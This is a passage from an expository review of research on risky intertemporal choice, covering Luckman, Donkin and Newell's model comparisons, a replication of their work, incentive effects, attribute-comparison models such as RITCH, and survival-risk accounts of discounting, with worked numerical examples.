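| Convex time budgets, certain payments (Andreoni and Sprenger) | How people split money between dates | People cannot do better by borrowing or saving elsewhere |
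| Convex time budgets, risky payments (Andreoni and Sprenger) | How splits change with the odds | Separate dice give people no extra reason to split |
| Packages of payments now and later (Abdellaoui and colleagues) | The value today of each package | Values on different dates add up |
| Curved budgets (Gerhardt and Suchy) | Splits, even with a linear function | Values on different dates add up, and the value function is a power function |

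## What did Luckman, Donkin and Newell find when they fitted one model to both?

The experiments in the previous section mostly estimate how curved the value function is, and several also test whether the curve is the same for gambles and delayed payments. Ash Luckman, Chris Donkin and Ben Newell, psychologists at the University of New South Wales, instead fitted a single model to all of a person's choices and checked whether two models did better. This tests the special-case assumption, which researchers usually take for granted when they model risky intertemporal choice.

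For a separable model, the assumption is that w(1) = 1, d(0) = 1, and v is the same for gambles and dated payments. Only the shared v is a real restriction, because w and d can be rescaled. For example, if w(1) were 0.9, a modeller could divide w by 0.9 and multiply v by 0.9 without changing any predicted choice. Anyone fitting the model to real choices must also decide whether risky and intertemporal choices share a choice function.

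Sharing one value function, v, across risk and delay matters most for options that involve both. Suppose someone's value function is x^0.37 for gambles and x^0.57 for delayed payments, with Prelec's r at 0.65 and a hyperbolic h of 0.1 a month. An even chance of $100 in a year is then worth $1.41 today under the gamble function, $6.29 under the delay function, and $2.98 if the gamble is first converted to a sure amount and then discounted. Choices that involve only risk or only delay can't show which value is right, however many are collected.

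### Fifty dollars now, or more with a catch

The 2015 study by Luckman and colleagues had three small experiments. Each participant chose repeatedly between $50 now for certain and a larger amount that was either risky or delayed. The larger amount was $55, $60, $65, $75, $90, $110, $140, $200, $330 or $1,000.

For each amount, the experimenters searched for the odds or the delay at which the person was indifferent, halving the remaining range after every choice. Suppose someone will give up $50 for a chance of $110 only when that chance is better than 86 percent. They take the $50 when the chance is 50 percent and again when it is 75 percent, then accept the gamble at 87.5 percent. The next offers are 81.3, 84.4, 85.9 and 86.7 percent, and the search stops because the last two are within a percentage point of each other. The search for delays worked the same way, starting at 48 months with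 a ceiling of 96, and stopped when two successive delays were within half a month of each other. Each person made 70 choices about gambles and between 70 and 80 about delays.

Luckman and colleagues then fitted two models to each person's choices. Both used a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter weighting curve, a hyperbolic discount function and the logit choice rule. The common model had four parameters: one exponent a, one noise parameter ε, the weighting parameter r and the discount parameter h. The separate model had six, because a and ε could each differ between gambles and delays.

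A model with more parameters always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty. The study used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, where a lower score is better:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to the choices the person made. With 145 choices, ln(n) is 4.98, so the two extra parameters add 9.95 to the separate model's score. To make up for this, the separate model has to raise ln(L) by about 5, which makes the whole set of choices about 145 times as probable. That requires raising the probability of each choice by only about 3.5 percent on average, for example from 0.70 to 0.725.

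| Experiment | Participants | Reward | Order of the two tasks | Common model won | Average probability of the common model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 adults | $10 | one, then the other | 10 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 20 first-year students | course credit | alternating | 10 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 60 first-year students | course credit | alternating | 36 | 0.58 |

The last column gives the probability, calculated from the BIC scores, that the common model is the better of the two. This probability was close to 0 or 1 for most individuals, so the evidence usually favoured one model clearly, even though the group split almost evenly between the two. Luckman and colleagues concluded that some people have one concept of utility and others have two.

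Chance is unlikely to explain the 45 people whose choices favoured the separate model. If everyone's choices followed the common model, the separate model should win by luck for only about one person in 145. (This figure comes from the standard large-sample theory of likelihoods, not from the paper.) But the separate model lets both the value people place on money and the consistency of their choices differ between tasks, so some of the 45 might value money identically in both but choose more erratically in one.

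Luckman and colleagues checked this with two intermediate models. The one with a shared value function and separate choice functions fitted 12 people best, and the one with separate value functions and a shared choice function fitted 15 best. They mention both models only in a footnote because so few people were best fitted by either, but the first is relevant again below.

### How much do the exponents show?

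Three people had implausible exponents for delay. The largest was 47.1, which would make $55 worth 89 times as much as $50. Among the other 98, the separate model's average exponent was 0.37 for gambles and 0.57 for delays. With these averages, $100 is worth 1.29 times as much as $50 in a gamble and 1.48 times as much in a dated payment. The exponent was below 1 for 96 people in gambles and for 80 people in delays.

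So extra money added less and less value in choices about delay as well as risk, which conflicts with the almost straight utility curve that Abdellaoui and colleagues had found for delays. Luckman and colleagues tested whether each average differed from 1 but not whether the two averages differed from each other, although the gap between them is in the same direction as in the economists' experiments. Estimates varied much more from person to person for delay than for risk.

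However, both averages depend heavily on the curves that the modellers chose. At the point of indifference with $50, the two halves of the model imply

(−ln p)ʳ = a × ln(X/50) for a gamble on X, and 1 + h × t = (X/50)ᵃ for a delay of t

Prelec also derived a weighting curve with a second parameter, β, which multiplies (−ln p)ʳ. With that curve, indifference points reveal only the ratio a/β. If the discount function is 1/(1 + ht)ˢ, as Green and Myerson proposed, they also reveal only a ratio, a/s. The noise in people's choices adds little information, since the halving procedure keeps most choices close to indifference.

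A person with a single exponent of 0.37 and an s of 0.65 would therefore have the same indifference points as someone with exponents of 0.37 for gambles and 0.57 for delays. So would a person with a single exponent of 0.57 and a β of 1.54, although that person would have to be quite pessimistic, giving an even chance a weight of only 0.30. Luckman and colleagues fixed β and s at 1, as most modellers do. When the separate model wins, then, the person may have two value functions, or one of the standard curves may be slightly wrong for them. The common model's wins are also weaker evidence, because two wrong curves could hide a real difference in a.

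Luckman and colleagues also raise the possibility that people compare attributes instead of utilities. If so, neither model describes how they choose, and it may not mean much that one model fits some people better and the other fits the rest.

### A stronger result, with priors

Luckman, Donkin and Newell followed up with *Can a single model account for both risky choices and inter-temporal choices* (2017, in print 2018), the paper that later researchers usually cite. Again, one group of participants, first-year psychology students who received course credit, made both risky and intertemporal choices. This time the psychologists used Bayesian model comparison, and a single model fitted most participants best. They concluded that both kinds of choice may be special cases of risky intertemporal choice, and that people interpreted the value of money very similarly in both.

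That result is clearer than the one from 2015, but it could depend on the method of comparison. BIC scores a model at its best-fitting parameter values. A full Bayesian comparison instead averages the model's fit over all the values it allows, weighted by a prior (a probability distribution over the parameters, chosen before looking at the data). A flexible model loses if its prior puts most of the weight on values that fit badly.

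Suppose a person's choices suggest that their exponents for gambles and delays differ by 0.2, with a standard error of 0.1. The common model assumes the true difference is zero, while the separate model allows a difference, with a normal prior centred on zero. If that prior has a standard deviation of 0.2, which makes modest differences likely, the data favour the separate model by 2.2 to 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the same data favour the common model by 2.7 to 1, because the separate model puts most of its prior probability on differences much larger than the one observed. Collecting more choices helps only gradually if the true difference is small.

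An informed prior is based on earlier studies or common sense about which values are plausible. *Considerations for choosing a prior*, a guide for experimental economists, suggests also checking whether a prior makes reasonable predictions about behaviour. The exponent of 47.1 would fail this check because it implies that $55 is worth 89 times as much as $50, which few people believe.

BIC behaves roughly as if the prior contained as much information as a single choice. In the example, that prior has a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is very wide when most exponents lie between 0 and 1. This biases the comparison towards the common model, and an informed prior should remove some of the bias. In Luckman's doctoral thesis, the common model was preferred under both BIC and Bayesian comparison with informed priors, which is some reassurance. However, priors on the other parameters matter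 too, and a different informed prior could still change the result for people near the borderline.

### The replication

Fidanoski and colleagues, economists who ran a replication, found the 2018 result remarkable given the existing literature and gave two reasons to doubt it. The students earned course credit, so their choices had no consequences for them. They also thought the experiment was too small, so the finding of no difference between the two kinds of choice could be spurious.

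In their own experiment, they paid some participants a flat fee and others for one randomly drawn choice. Risky and intertemporal choices differed significantly, both for the whole group and for individuals. They favoured a model with a common value function and separate choice functions, the intermediate model that had been the best model for only 12 of 101 people in 2015.

The replication therefore agrees with the 2018 paper about how people value money but not about noise. How much that disagreement matters depends on what separate choice functions mean. Under the logit rule, doubling ε has the same effect on choices as doubling every value. If someone's ε is twice as high for delays as for gambles, it could mean that they choose more consistently when comparing dates. It could equally mean that their noise stays the same and the $50 is worth 4.25 units beside a gamble but 8.5 beside a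 delayed payment (taking a as 0.37).

The second description is hard to reconcile with any theory that gives each option one value, because $50 now for certain is the same option in both tasks. But it has some independent support. In *Now for sure or later with a risk*, Konstantinidis, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues modelled people's choices together with their response times. In their best-fitting model, the value of a fixed option, paid immediately and for certain, depended on the option it was paired with. For ordinary purposes I lean towards the first description, since noise can differ between tasks for simple reasons, such as one being harder.

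The criticism about sample size is partly right. The 2015 study's 56 out of 101 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 46 to 65 percent. But recruiting more people would not make the classification of any one person more reliable, and that classification favors the simpler model when data are scarce. With 145 choices, a person's two exponents have to be more than about 2.2 standard errors apart before BIC favors the model with two exponents, so it will usually place someone with a real but modest difference in the common group. Only more choices per person, or choices that better reveal the value function, would fix this.

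Fidanoski and colleagues' result is sensitive to the choice of prior, as one would expect if many participants are near the borderline. The replication therefore has not shown the 2018 conclusion to be wrong, since the two papers' results could differ partly because of their priors.

The order of the two tasks changed people's intertemporal choices, but not their risky choices or which model won. This matters for a test of common parameters because someone who has just worked through a series of gambles may carry that way of thinking over to the delays, and so appear to use one model for both. The 2015 results are compatible with this, since the common model won for 10 of the 21 people who finished one task before starting the other and for 46 of the 80 who alternated. But a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the people in the first experiment also differed in age and in how the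 experimenters rewarded them.

### Does real money change the answer?

Economists usually pay people according to their choices, while psychologists often don't. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. In *Experimental evidence on the effect of incentives and domain in risk aversion*, Mentzakis and Sadeh (2021) review earlier work on gambles. Four studies found that real payments made people more cautious, two found that people took more risks, and another found no difference except in a complicated gamble with several stages. There is less evidence on delays. A 1995 study by Kirby and Maraković found higher discount rates when the money was real. A 1999 study by Coller and Williams at first seemed to agree, but its result became less clear once they dealt with problems in the data.

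Mentzakis and Sadeh ran a test at a British university. Half of the sessions used hypothetical rewards and half used real ones. The rewards were either money or bee-friendly plants for the campus. Participants answered 18 questions about whether they preferred a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later, and picked one of five gambles, which ranged from a sure £50 to an even chance of £5 or £162.50. On average, real rewards made little difference to either task. But they raised discount rates for money once the analysis accounted for people's usual spending, and lowered discount rates for plants among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking.

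The incentives were weak, though, because the experimenters paid only one participant for the gambles and one for the delays, on a single randomly drawn choice. Any given answer was very unlikely to be paid out, so a null result is little evidence of what would happen if every choice had a good chance of being real.

Fidanoski and colleagues' own comparison counts against their first criticism. Participants on a flat payment had no more reason to answer carefully than students earning course credit. Yet at the group level, the flat-payment participants' choices did not differ significantly from those of participants whose choices could pay out. The lack of real money in Sydney therefore probably does not explain why the two teams disagree. However, the comparison itself found no difference, the kind of result Fidanoski and colleagues distrusted in the 2018 paper.

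Payment may also change how consistently people choose without changing their average choices. Mentzakis and Sadeh cite a review of 74 experiments in which payment had no effect on average performance but reduced its variance. Less variable answers mean a higher ε, the parameter on which the original and the replication disagree. If payment made people more consistent about gambles than about delays, or the reverse, the two tasks could need separate choice functions even if average choices stayed the same. But the replication's preferred model was the same under both payment schemes, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

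### What these tests leave out

All of these tests used separable models, and none fitted dual-process utility theory, so they provide no direct evidence for or against Schneider's formula. Schneider's model also treats gambles and dated payments as special cases, with the same u and θ for both. A better fit for a common model therefore supports the general idea of one theory without favouring either version of it.

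The 2015 design also avoided the choices that cause separable models the most trouble. The smaller amount was always $50, so the experiment could not test what happens when both prizes grow, which is where the magnitude and peanuts effects conflict. The $50 was also always immediate and certain, so the two options never shared a delay or a risk that should cancel in a separable model. A common separable model could therefore fit all these choices perfectly and still fail to predict the choices between guilder amounts in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment.

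The same data could test Schneider's model fairly severely. If the simplified formula has a square-root u and a θ of 0.1, the $50 is worth 11.36 and a delayed payment of X is always worth more than 0.1 × X. A person with these values would therefore wait any length of time for more than about $114. In the experiment, the search would run up to the 96-month ceiling for $140, $200, $330 and $1,000. With the same u, anyone with a θ above about 0.007 would reach the ceiling for the $1,000.

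Luckman and colleagues chose the ceiling after pilot testing, presumably so that most people would stop waiting before they reached it. If few participants reached it, that would be hard to reconcile with a perfectly patient System 2. Letting System 2 discount by 1 percent a month helps. The person with a θ of 0.1 would then give up on the $200 after about 56 months, though they would still wait the full eight years for $330.

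A common version of the simplified model has five parameters: one exponent, one θ, one discount factor for System 1, one weighting parameter and one ε. For a person with 145 choices, it would beat the common separable model if it raised ln(L) by about 2.5. It could lose to the six-parameter separate model only if that model's ln(L) were higher by at least the same amount. The average exponents of 0.37 and 0.57 differ in the direction Schneider's model would produce. Refitting the choices with the five-parameter version would show whether one θ can account for the people who seemed to need two value functions.

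## Do people compare utilities, or compare amounts, odds and delays directly?

Most models of risky intertemporal choice make the special-case assumption and also assume that people choose by comparing utilities. *People Wait Longer when the Alternative is Risky* (Luckman, Donkin and Newell, 2017) tested the second assumption in two experiments.

### Equal apart, unequal together

Participants first showed which risky rewards and which delayed rewards they found as good as a sure sum paid immediately. Suppose someone finds $50 now as good as an 86 percent chance of $110 now, and also as good as a certain $110 in ten months. If every option has one value, then

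V(86% of $110 now) = V($50 now) = V($110 in 10 months)

When choosing between the gamble and the delayed payment, this person should pick each about half the time. Participants instead tended to take the delayed payment, and this tendency grew with the size of the reward.

This argument does not depend on the shape of any function or on separability, so the result also counts against dual-process utility theory with a fixed θ. Schneider's 2016 version, in which θ can change with the task, could accommodate it. In the simplified formula with a square-root u, a δ of 0.8 a month and Prelec's r at 0.65, a θ of 0.1 makes $50 now, a 64 percent chance of $100 now and a certain $100 in eight and a half months all worth about 11.4. If θ rose to 0.2 in the direct choice, the delayed payment would be worth 21.2 and the gamble 17.2. A sure $50 now may well be more tempting than a chance of money, which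 would keep θ low during the matching. But nobody has measured θ separately in the two tasks, so this explanation is untested.

Noise alone cannot explain the preference, because people choosing between equally good options would still pick each one about half the time. Random errors in the matching stage would make the delayed payment slightly too good for some people and the gamble too good for others.

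Systematic errors in matching are a bigger worry. In a halving search like the one Luckman and colleagues used in 2015, a careless early answer can't be corrected, because the search never returns to the half it has discarded. Someone whose true indifference point is an 86 percent chance, but who accepts a 50 percent chance by mistake, ends up with a gamble much worse than $50, and in a direct choice would sensibly prefer the delayed payment. An early mistake about delays often has the opposite effect, so mistakes need not favour either option overall.

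A maximum delay is a bigger problem. If the search stops at eight years, it records eight years for someone who would have waited twelve for $1,000, and that person then really does prefer the delayed payment to the option it was matched with. This bias favours waiting and grows with the amounts, which is the pattern Luckman and colleagues found. Analysing only the people and amounts whose searches ended well short of the maximum would test whether the bias explains that pattern.

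People may also weigh options differently when they match them than when they choose between them. *Modeling the subjective value of monetary outcomes under risk and delay* compared pricing with choosing for options that were both risky and delayed. People focused more on payoffs, and showed more self-control and risk aversion, when they named prices than when they chose. If matching resembles pricing, moving from matching to choosing should make people less patient and more willing to gamble, but the 2017 participants moved in the opposite direction.

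Luckman and colleagues' exploratory modelling suggests that people discount delay at a different rate when weighing it against risk than when delay is the only drawback. This explained the choices better than a change in probability weighting. It would also explain why the size of the reward matters. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and the hyperbolic h is 0.1 a month in the matching stage but 0.05 in the direct choice. For $100, the matched delay is about four months, and the lower rate makes the delayed payment worth 17 percent more than the gamble. For $1,000, the matched delay is almost three years, and the difference is 63 percent. A utility theory can describe this only by giving the same delayed payment different values depending on what it is compared with.

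### How to choose without valuing anything

The best-known attribute-comparison model for delays is the intertemporal choice heuristic, or ITCH, by Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?* It uses both the absolute difference between two amounts and the relative difference, and does the same for delays. Leaving out a constant, the score in favour of the larger, later payment is

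score = a₁(x₂ − x₁) + a₂(x₂ − x₁)/x̄ − b₁(t₂ − t₁) − b₂(t₂ − t₁)/t̄

Here x̄ is the average of the two amounts and t̄ is the average of the two delays. The logit rule turns the score into a probability.

The relative terms separate the heuristic from a utility theory. With only the absolute terms, the score is (a₁x₂ − b₁t₂) − (a₁x₁ − b₁t₁), the difference between two overall values. A person who subtracts delays from delays would then always make the same choices as a person who values each option as a₁x − b₁t. The relative terms divide by an average of both options, so an option's contribution to the score depends on the alternative.

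The risky intertemporal choice heuristic (RITCH) adds probability in the same way, with one term for the absolute difference between the options' probabilities and another for the relative difference. The absolute term produces the common ratio effect, because 100 percent exceeds 80 percent by 20 points, while 25 percent exceeds 20 percent by only 5. The relative difference is 22 percent in both cases.

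For a worked example using Keren and Roelofsma's guilders, let a₁ = 0.02 per guilder, a₂ = 8, b₁ = 0.05 per week and b₂ = 1.1. These weights are chosen to fit the experiment's first two results.

| Choice | Amount terms | Delay terms | Score | Predicted share taking the smaller sum | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 110 in 4 weeks | 0.96 | 2.40 | −1.44 | 81% | 82% |
| 100 in 26 weeks or 110 in 30 weeks | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 35% | 37% |
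| 1,000 now or 1,100 in 4 weeks | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 | 41% | not tested |
| 50% chance of 100 now or of 110 in 4 weeks | 0.96 | 2.40 | −1.44 | 81% | 39% |

The four-week gap is large relative to an average delay of two weeks but small relative to an average of 28 weeks, so people become more patient when both payments move into the future. Multiplying the amounts by ten raises only the absolute term for money, which produces the magnitude effect. Both effects arise without a discount function or value function.

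The last row is a serious problem for RITCH because both probability terms are zero when the options have the same odds, so changing those odds cannot change the prediction. In this additive form, RITCH obeys dimensional independence as strictly as a separable model does. It therefore cannot explain why uncertainty made people more patient, why a shared delay made them more willing to gamble, or why most people waited for €100 but took the risk for €5. It also has trouble explaining the peanuts effect, since a positive a₁ makes larger stakes favour the gamble as well as the wait.

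### Seven models and almost 4,000 choices

In a 2020 *Psychological Review* paper, Luckman, Donkin and Newell tested seven models' predictions for six types of risky intertemporal choice against almost 4,000 choices. The experiment varied the size of the prizes, whether an option was certain, and whether an option was immediate. RITCH, a model they introduced for such choices, accounted for the data best.

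Luckman's thesis reports a similar comparison, and its method makes the result more convincing than an ordinary test of fit would. Luckman estimated each model's parameters from a baseline set of choices, then used those estimates to predict the choices under each manipulation. A flexible model has little advantage in such a test because it can't adjust to the new data. RITCH predicted best under all three manipulations.

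The less successful models included those that translate one dimension into the other, treating a delay as a reduction in the odds or a risk as an extra wait. Baucells and Heukamp's trade-off between probability and time rests on a similar idea. If a 26-week delay is equivalent to halving the odds, delaying both options by 26 weeks must have the same effect as halving both probabilities, whatever the options are. Keren and Roelofsma's results seem to fit this prediction, since 37 percent of people took the 100 guilders when both options were delayed and 39 percent did when both probabilities were halved. In the 2020 experiment, however, the certainty and immediacy manipulations had different effects, which the translation models could not predict.

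Schneider's model does not share this particular fault, because delays and lower odds change the balance between its two systems in different ways.

Luckman and colleagues suggest that future theories should treat risk and time as independent dimensions. That fits their data but is hard to reconcile with the fourth row of the table. Probably, either the interactions between risk and delay are weaker or less general than the famous experiments suggest, or RITCH won because its rivals were worse. The disagreements over whether risk increases patience fit the first explanation. If the second is correct, a model with the right interaction could beat RITCH.

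### Did the discounting models get a fair trial?

Evidence that people compare attributes directly is strongest for choices involving delays, but it depends on how researchers compare the models. Ericson and colleagues fitted models to some of their data and used them to predict the rest. Heuristic models predicted better than exponential and hyperbolic discounting, which did little better than chance.

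Wulff and van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, reanalysed the same data and got a different answer. They fitted each participant separately instead of pooling everyone, removed a bias parameter from the heuristics, and gave the discounting models a different choice function. They also scored predictions by the probability each model assigned to the actual choices, the same criterion used to fit the models. All the adjusted discounting models then outperformed the heuristics, though one heuristic still described a substantial minority of participants best.

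The new choice function deserves a closer look, because it makes the probability of choosing an option depend on the ratio of the two values instead of the difference:

P(choose option 1) = V₁ˢ / (V₁ˢ + V₂ˢ)

This is the logit rule applied to s × ln(V₁/V₂), which in a separable model is a sum of relative advantages. The improved discounting models are therefore mathematically identical to models in which people compare amounts with amounts and delays with delays. Their success is not evidence that people value each option as a whole.

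The data were also not ideal for the question, because the largest sum was $101,000, the longest wait was six weeks, and each person made only 25 choices. Wulff and van den Bos themselves doubt that choices alone can support strong claims about mental processes, and recommend adding data on those processes, such as eye movements.

### What response times add

Konstantinidis and colleagues measured how quickly forty students in Sydney chose between sums of money. Each student made 380 choices between $100 now and a larger sum later, and 380 between $100 for certain and a chance of a larger sum. The experimenters asked them to answer quickly. The students took an average of 1.9 seconds on the delay choices and 1.4 seconds on the gambles, and were slowest on choices that split the group evenly.

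The researchers fitted an accumulator model, in which evidence for each option builds up at its own rate and the first to reach a threshold wins. They compared three accounts of the rate for the fixed $100:

- The rate stays the same whatever the alternative is.
- It falls as the alternative improves, by exactly as much as the alternative's own rate rises.
- It falls as the alternative improves, but with its own weights for amount, delay and odds.

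Their scores were 65,767, 60,519 and 58,439, on a criterion where lower is better. Under the best-scoring account's estimates, the typical rate for $100 now is 2.96 when paired with $120 in 38 months but 0.71 when paired with $300 in 20 months. In a second experiment, four graduate students each made 7,220 choices between $100 now and options that were both risky and delayed, and the ranking was the same.

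Konstantinidis and colleagues take this as evidence against theories that give every option a fixed value, but most of the improvement is consistent with such theories. Someone who gives both options fixed values, and accumulates evidence according to the difference between them, would also have a lower rate for the $100 beside a better alternative. This fits the middle account, which supplies over two thirds of the total gain in score. Only the remaining gain, from letting the weights differ between the options, counts against a simple difference in values. Standard utility models also predicted the choices almost exactly as well as the accumulator model, whose advantage is that it predicts response times too.

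Guo, Ikink and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*, asked whether the same people use the same procedure in both domains. Dutch students chose between €5 now and a larger amount, from €8 to €50, that would be paid either later or only with some probability. Some of the dates and odds were given as ranges. After exclusions for inattention and changes of mind, the main analysis included 669 people. It used drift-diffusion models, in which a single running total of evidence moves towards one option or the other.

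Models that weighed differences in attributes best described people's choices about delays, while models that combined amount and odds into one value best described their choices between gambles. People whose delay choices favoured attribute comparison were no more likely to favour it for gambles, with a correlation of −0.03. This appears to be the clearest evidence so far that one process does not produce both kinds of choice.

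The design weakens that conclusion, however. The alternative was always €5 now, and the screen did not show it. The winning model for delays has terms for the extra money, the extra delay, and the product of the two. Since the €5 never changes, all three depend only on the option on the screen. A person who gave that option an overall value and took it whenever the value was high enough would be indistinguishable from one who compared attributes. The study is therefore better evidence about the formula than about the procedure, because it shows that a sum with an interaction beats hyperbolic discounting for delays.

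The hyperbolic models were also at a disadvantage because they assumed that value rises linearly with the amount of money, while the models for gambles allowed a curve. Even so, the best hyperbolic model came close to the winner, with a median score for predictive accuracy of −179.02 against −178.65. The gap was much wider for gambles, where the best integrated model scored −172.61 and the best attribute model scored −180.46.

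### Asking people which difference looks bigger

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Incommensurable Quantities*, asked people about the comparison directly. Their theory, the equate-to-differentiate model, is simpler than ITCH. In this model, a person treats the smaller of two differences as zero and chooses by the larger one. Someone offered £4.50 today or £7.70 in 28 days waits if the difference in money seems bigger than the difference in time.

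After making their choices, people rated which of the two gaps was bigger, on a picture of a scale that tilts to one side or the other. Four familiar effects appeared in the choices:

| Choice | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4.50 today or £7.70 in 28 days | both 100 days later | 52% wait | 86% wait |
| £4.50 today or £7.70 in 28 days | Thai baht instead of pounds | 52% wait | 27% wait |
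| ¥32,500 at 72% or ¥65,000 at 36% | odds cut to 0.8% and 0.4% | 19% take the larger prize | 72% take it |
| $1 at 50% or $2 at 25% | prizes × 1,000 | 41% take the larger prize | 25% take it |

In each case the ratings shifted with the choices and statistically accounted for part of the change. Because this happened with both delays (the first two rows) and gambles (the last two), Shen and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of choice may share a mechanism based on comparing dimensions.

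However, the ratings may not reveal much about the mechanism. Everyone chose first and rated afterwards, so people could have given ratings that justified their choices. The researchers kept this order because an earlier experiment had found that the order made no difference. A more basic problem is that people who compare utilities can also answer the question, and by "the money gap is bigger than the time gap" they may mean "I would rather wait". The ratings also left much of the effect of each change unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the larger difference alone decides the choice.

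The tradeoff model, another attribute model, compares the difference between the subjective values of two amounts with the difference between two weighted delays. Scholten, Walters and colleagues (2024), in *The unified tradeoff model*, argue that it covers more findings on intertemporal choice than any other attribute model, but with the drawback that it has many partly overlapping versions. Its simplest version would again be equivalent to giving each option a value equal to v(x), the subjective value of its amount, minus a penalty for its delay.

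According to *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, interval effects are one reason researchers turned to models in which people compare amounts and delays directly. Suppose a payment loses 10 percent of its value to someone when it is delayed from now to six months, and another 10 percent when it is delayed from six months to twelve, but only 15 percent when it is delayed the whole year in one step. A single discount function can't produce this pattern, because the two six-month losses imply a loss of 19 percent over the year (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). People who look at the gap between dates rather than the dates themselves can easily produce it. The pattern is therefore much better evidence for direct comparison than a good fit to choices against a fixed alternative.

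### Why a utility model can fit anyway

Luckman and colleagues found that a single utility model described most participants' risky and intertemporal choices. They also found that when people choose directly between risky and delayed options, their choices are inconsistent with comparing utilities, though the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

Every choice in the 2015 experiments included $50 now for certain as one option. Someone who compares attributes with fixed weights gives each gamble and each delayed payment a score relative to that $50, and the score behaves exactly like a utility. Their choices would fit a common model if they compared $50 with $110 in the same way in both tasks, even if they never valued a whole option. The shared value function would then describe how they compare amounts, and they could still treat odds and delays quite differently.

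Models that describe different mental steps can often make similar predictions. He, Zhao and Bhatia, in *An Ontology of Decision Models*, mapped 89 models of risky and intertemporal choice using landscaping, which tests how well models fit data generated by other models. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence for a group of models with similar predictions than for any one of them.

The 2017 result is stronger evidence against attribute comparison than Luckman and colleagues' conclusions suggest. If the gamble and the delayed payment offer the same amount, RITCH also predicts indifference. This calculation is not in their papers, and it leaves out constant terms. In the matching stage, the advantage of $110 over $50 equals both the disadvantage of 86 percent odds and the disadvantage of a ten-month wait. In the direct choice, the amounts cancel, leaving two equal disadvantages. So the preference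 for waiting counts against any rule with fixed weights, whether people apply it to whole options or to attributes.

The result seems to require that the weights change with the choice, so that a delay matters less when there is also a risk to consider. A lower discount rate for delays that compete with risk has the same effect. Keren and Roelofsma's reversal could then be an example of this change, because merely mentioning odds would make people pay less attention to the four weeks. But the weights on delay would have to fall by almost four fifths to get from 82 to 39 percent in the worked example, and some studies found the opposite, that risk made people less patient.

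Another possibility is that people have values but compare them imprecisely. In Shubatt and Yang (2024), *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, a comparison is hard when each option has large advantages over the other, and easy when one option has almost all the advantages. This difficulty alone can produce what looks like probability weighting and hyperbolic discounting. Their experiments also reversed some classic patterns by changing the trade-offs. This kind of theory could explain why Fidanoski and colleagues found a common value function but separate choice functions, if trading money against time is harder or easier than trading it against odds.

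An experiment could distinguish shifting weights from the matching errors described earlier. People would choose between two certain payments on different dates, then between the same payments with only a 99 percent chance of receiving the later one. This small risk makes waiting slightly worse, so any utility theory that respects dominance predicts slightly less patience. If adding odds makes people give less weight to delay, they should become more patient, and errors from an earlier matching stage could not explain the change.

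## Can delay be treated as a kind of risk, or both be traced to a common cause?

A promise of 110 guilders in four weeks might never be paid. The payer could forget or go bankrupt, and the person waiting could move away or die. If people discount delayed payments because they doubt they will receive them, their impatience is partly caution about risk, and one attitude to risk might explain both risky and intertemporal choice without a second system. Other theorists treat risk as a kind of delay, or trace both sets of anomalies to another cause, such as the effort of working out what an option is worth.

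### Payments that may never arrive

The economist Yoram Halevy built this doubt into a formal theory in 2008, and Epper and Fehr-Duda extended it. They assume that every delayed payment, even one that an experimenter calls certain, has a constant chance s of surviving each period. A payment x with stated odds p after t periods then has a real chance of p × sᵗ, and is worth

V = w(p × sᵗ) × ρᵗ × v(x)

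ρ is a constant discount factor, which can be 1. If the weighting curve w were a straight line, the doubt would act like a slightly higher discount rate and would explain none of the anomalies. The model explains them because w is steep near certainty.

Suppose that a delayed payment carries a 1 percent risk of non-payment per week, and that a person weights probabilities by Prelec's curve with r = 0.65 and has a linear value function and no other impatience. The first week of waiting then reduces the payment's value by 4.9 percent. The thirteenth week adds the same risk but reduces the remaining value by only 1.3 percent.

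With these values the formula also covers Keren and Roelofsma's whole experiment, including a version with 90 percent odds. The table gives the value of 110 guilders four weeks later for every 100 units of value in the sooner payment, so a figure above 100 means that the person should wait. (The calculations are not in either paper.)

| Odds of both payments | Model, sooner payment now | Share who waited | Model, sooner payment in 26 weeks | Share who waited |
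|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 18% | 106 | 63% |
| 90% | 104 | 46% | 106 | 75% |
| 50% | 107 | 61% | 107 | 67% |

The model gets five of the six majorities right and narrowly misses the sixth. It also captures how the effect of delay shrinks as the odds fall. Adding 26 weeks raised the share who waited by 45 points when the payments were certain, by 29 points at 90 percent odds and by 6 at 50 percent, while the model's figures rise by 8, 2 and less than 1. Dual-process utility theory had difficulty accounting for the size of these effects, because 50 percent odds barely change the balance between its two systems. In this model, the effect of 50 percent odds is easily large enough.

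The same values reproduce the choice between €9 for certain and an 80 percent chance of €12. When both options pay now, the gamble is worth €8.23, so the person takes the €9. When both pay in three months, the gamble is worth as much as a sure €9.42 on that date, so the person chooses the gamble.

A risk of 1 percent a week adds up to 41 percent a year, far more doubt than most students would admit to. If w is more strongly curved, a smaller risk is enough. At r = 0.5, a weekly risk of 0.25 percent, or 12 percent a year, can explain the guilder choices, though not the €9 and €12 choices. Epper and Fehr-Duda report that people who said they saw the future as more uncertain also had lower estimated values of s, which is some evidence that s measures real doubt.

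The theory also explains interval effects, in which people discount a year's wait less when they consider it as a whole than when they split it into two halves. Someone who considers each half-year separately applies the weighting curve twice. With r at 0.65, a person who discounts by 10 percent for each half-year discounts by 19 percent in total, but by only 15 percent if they consider the year as a whole. Interval effects are therefore weaker evidence that people compare dates directly than they seemed.

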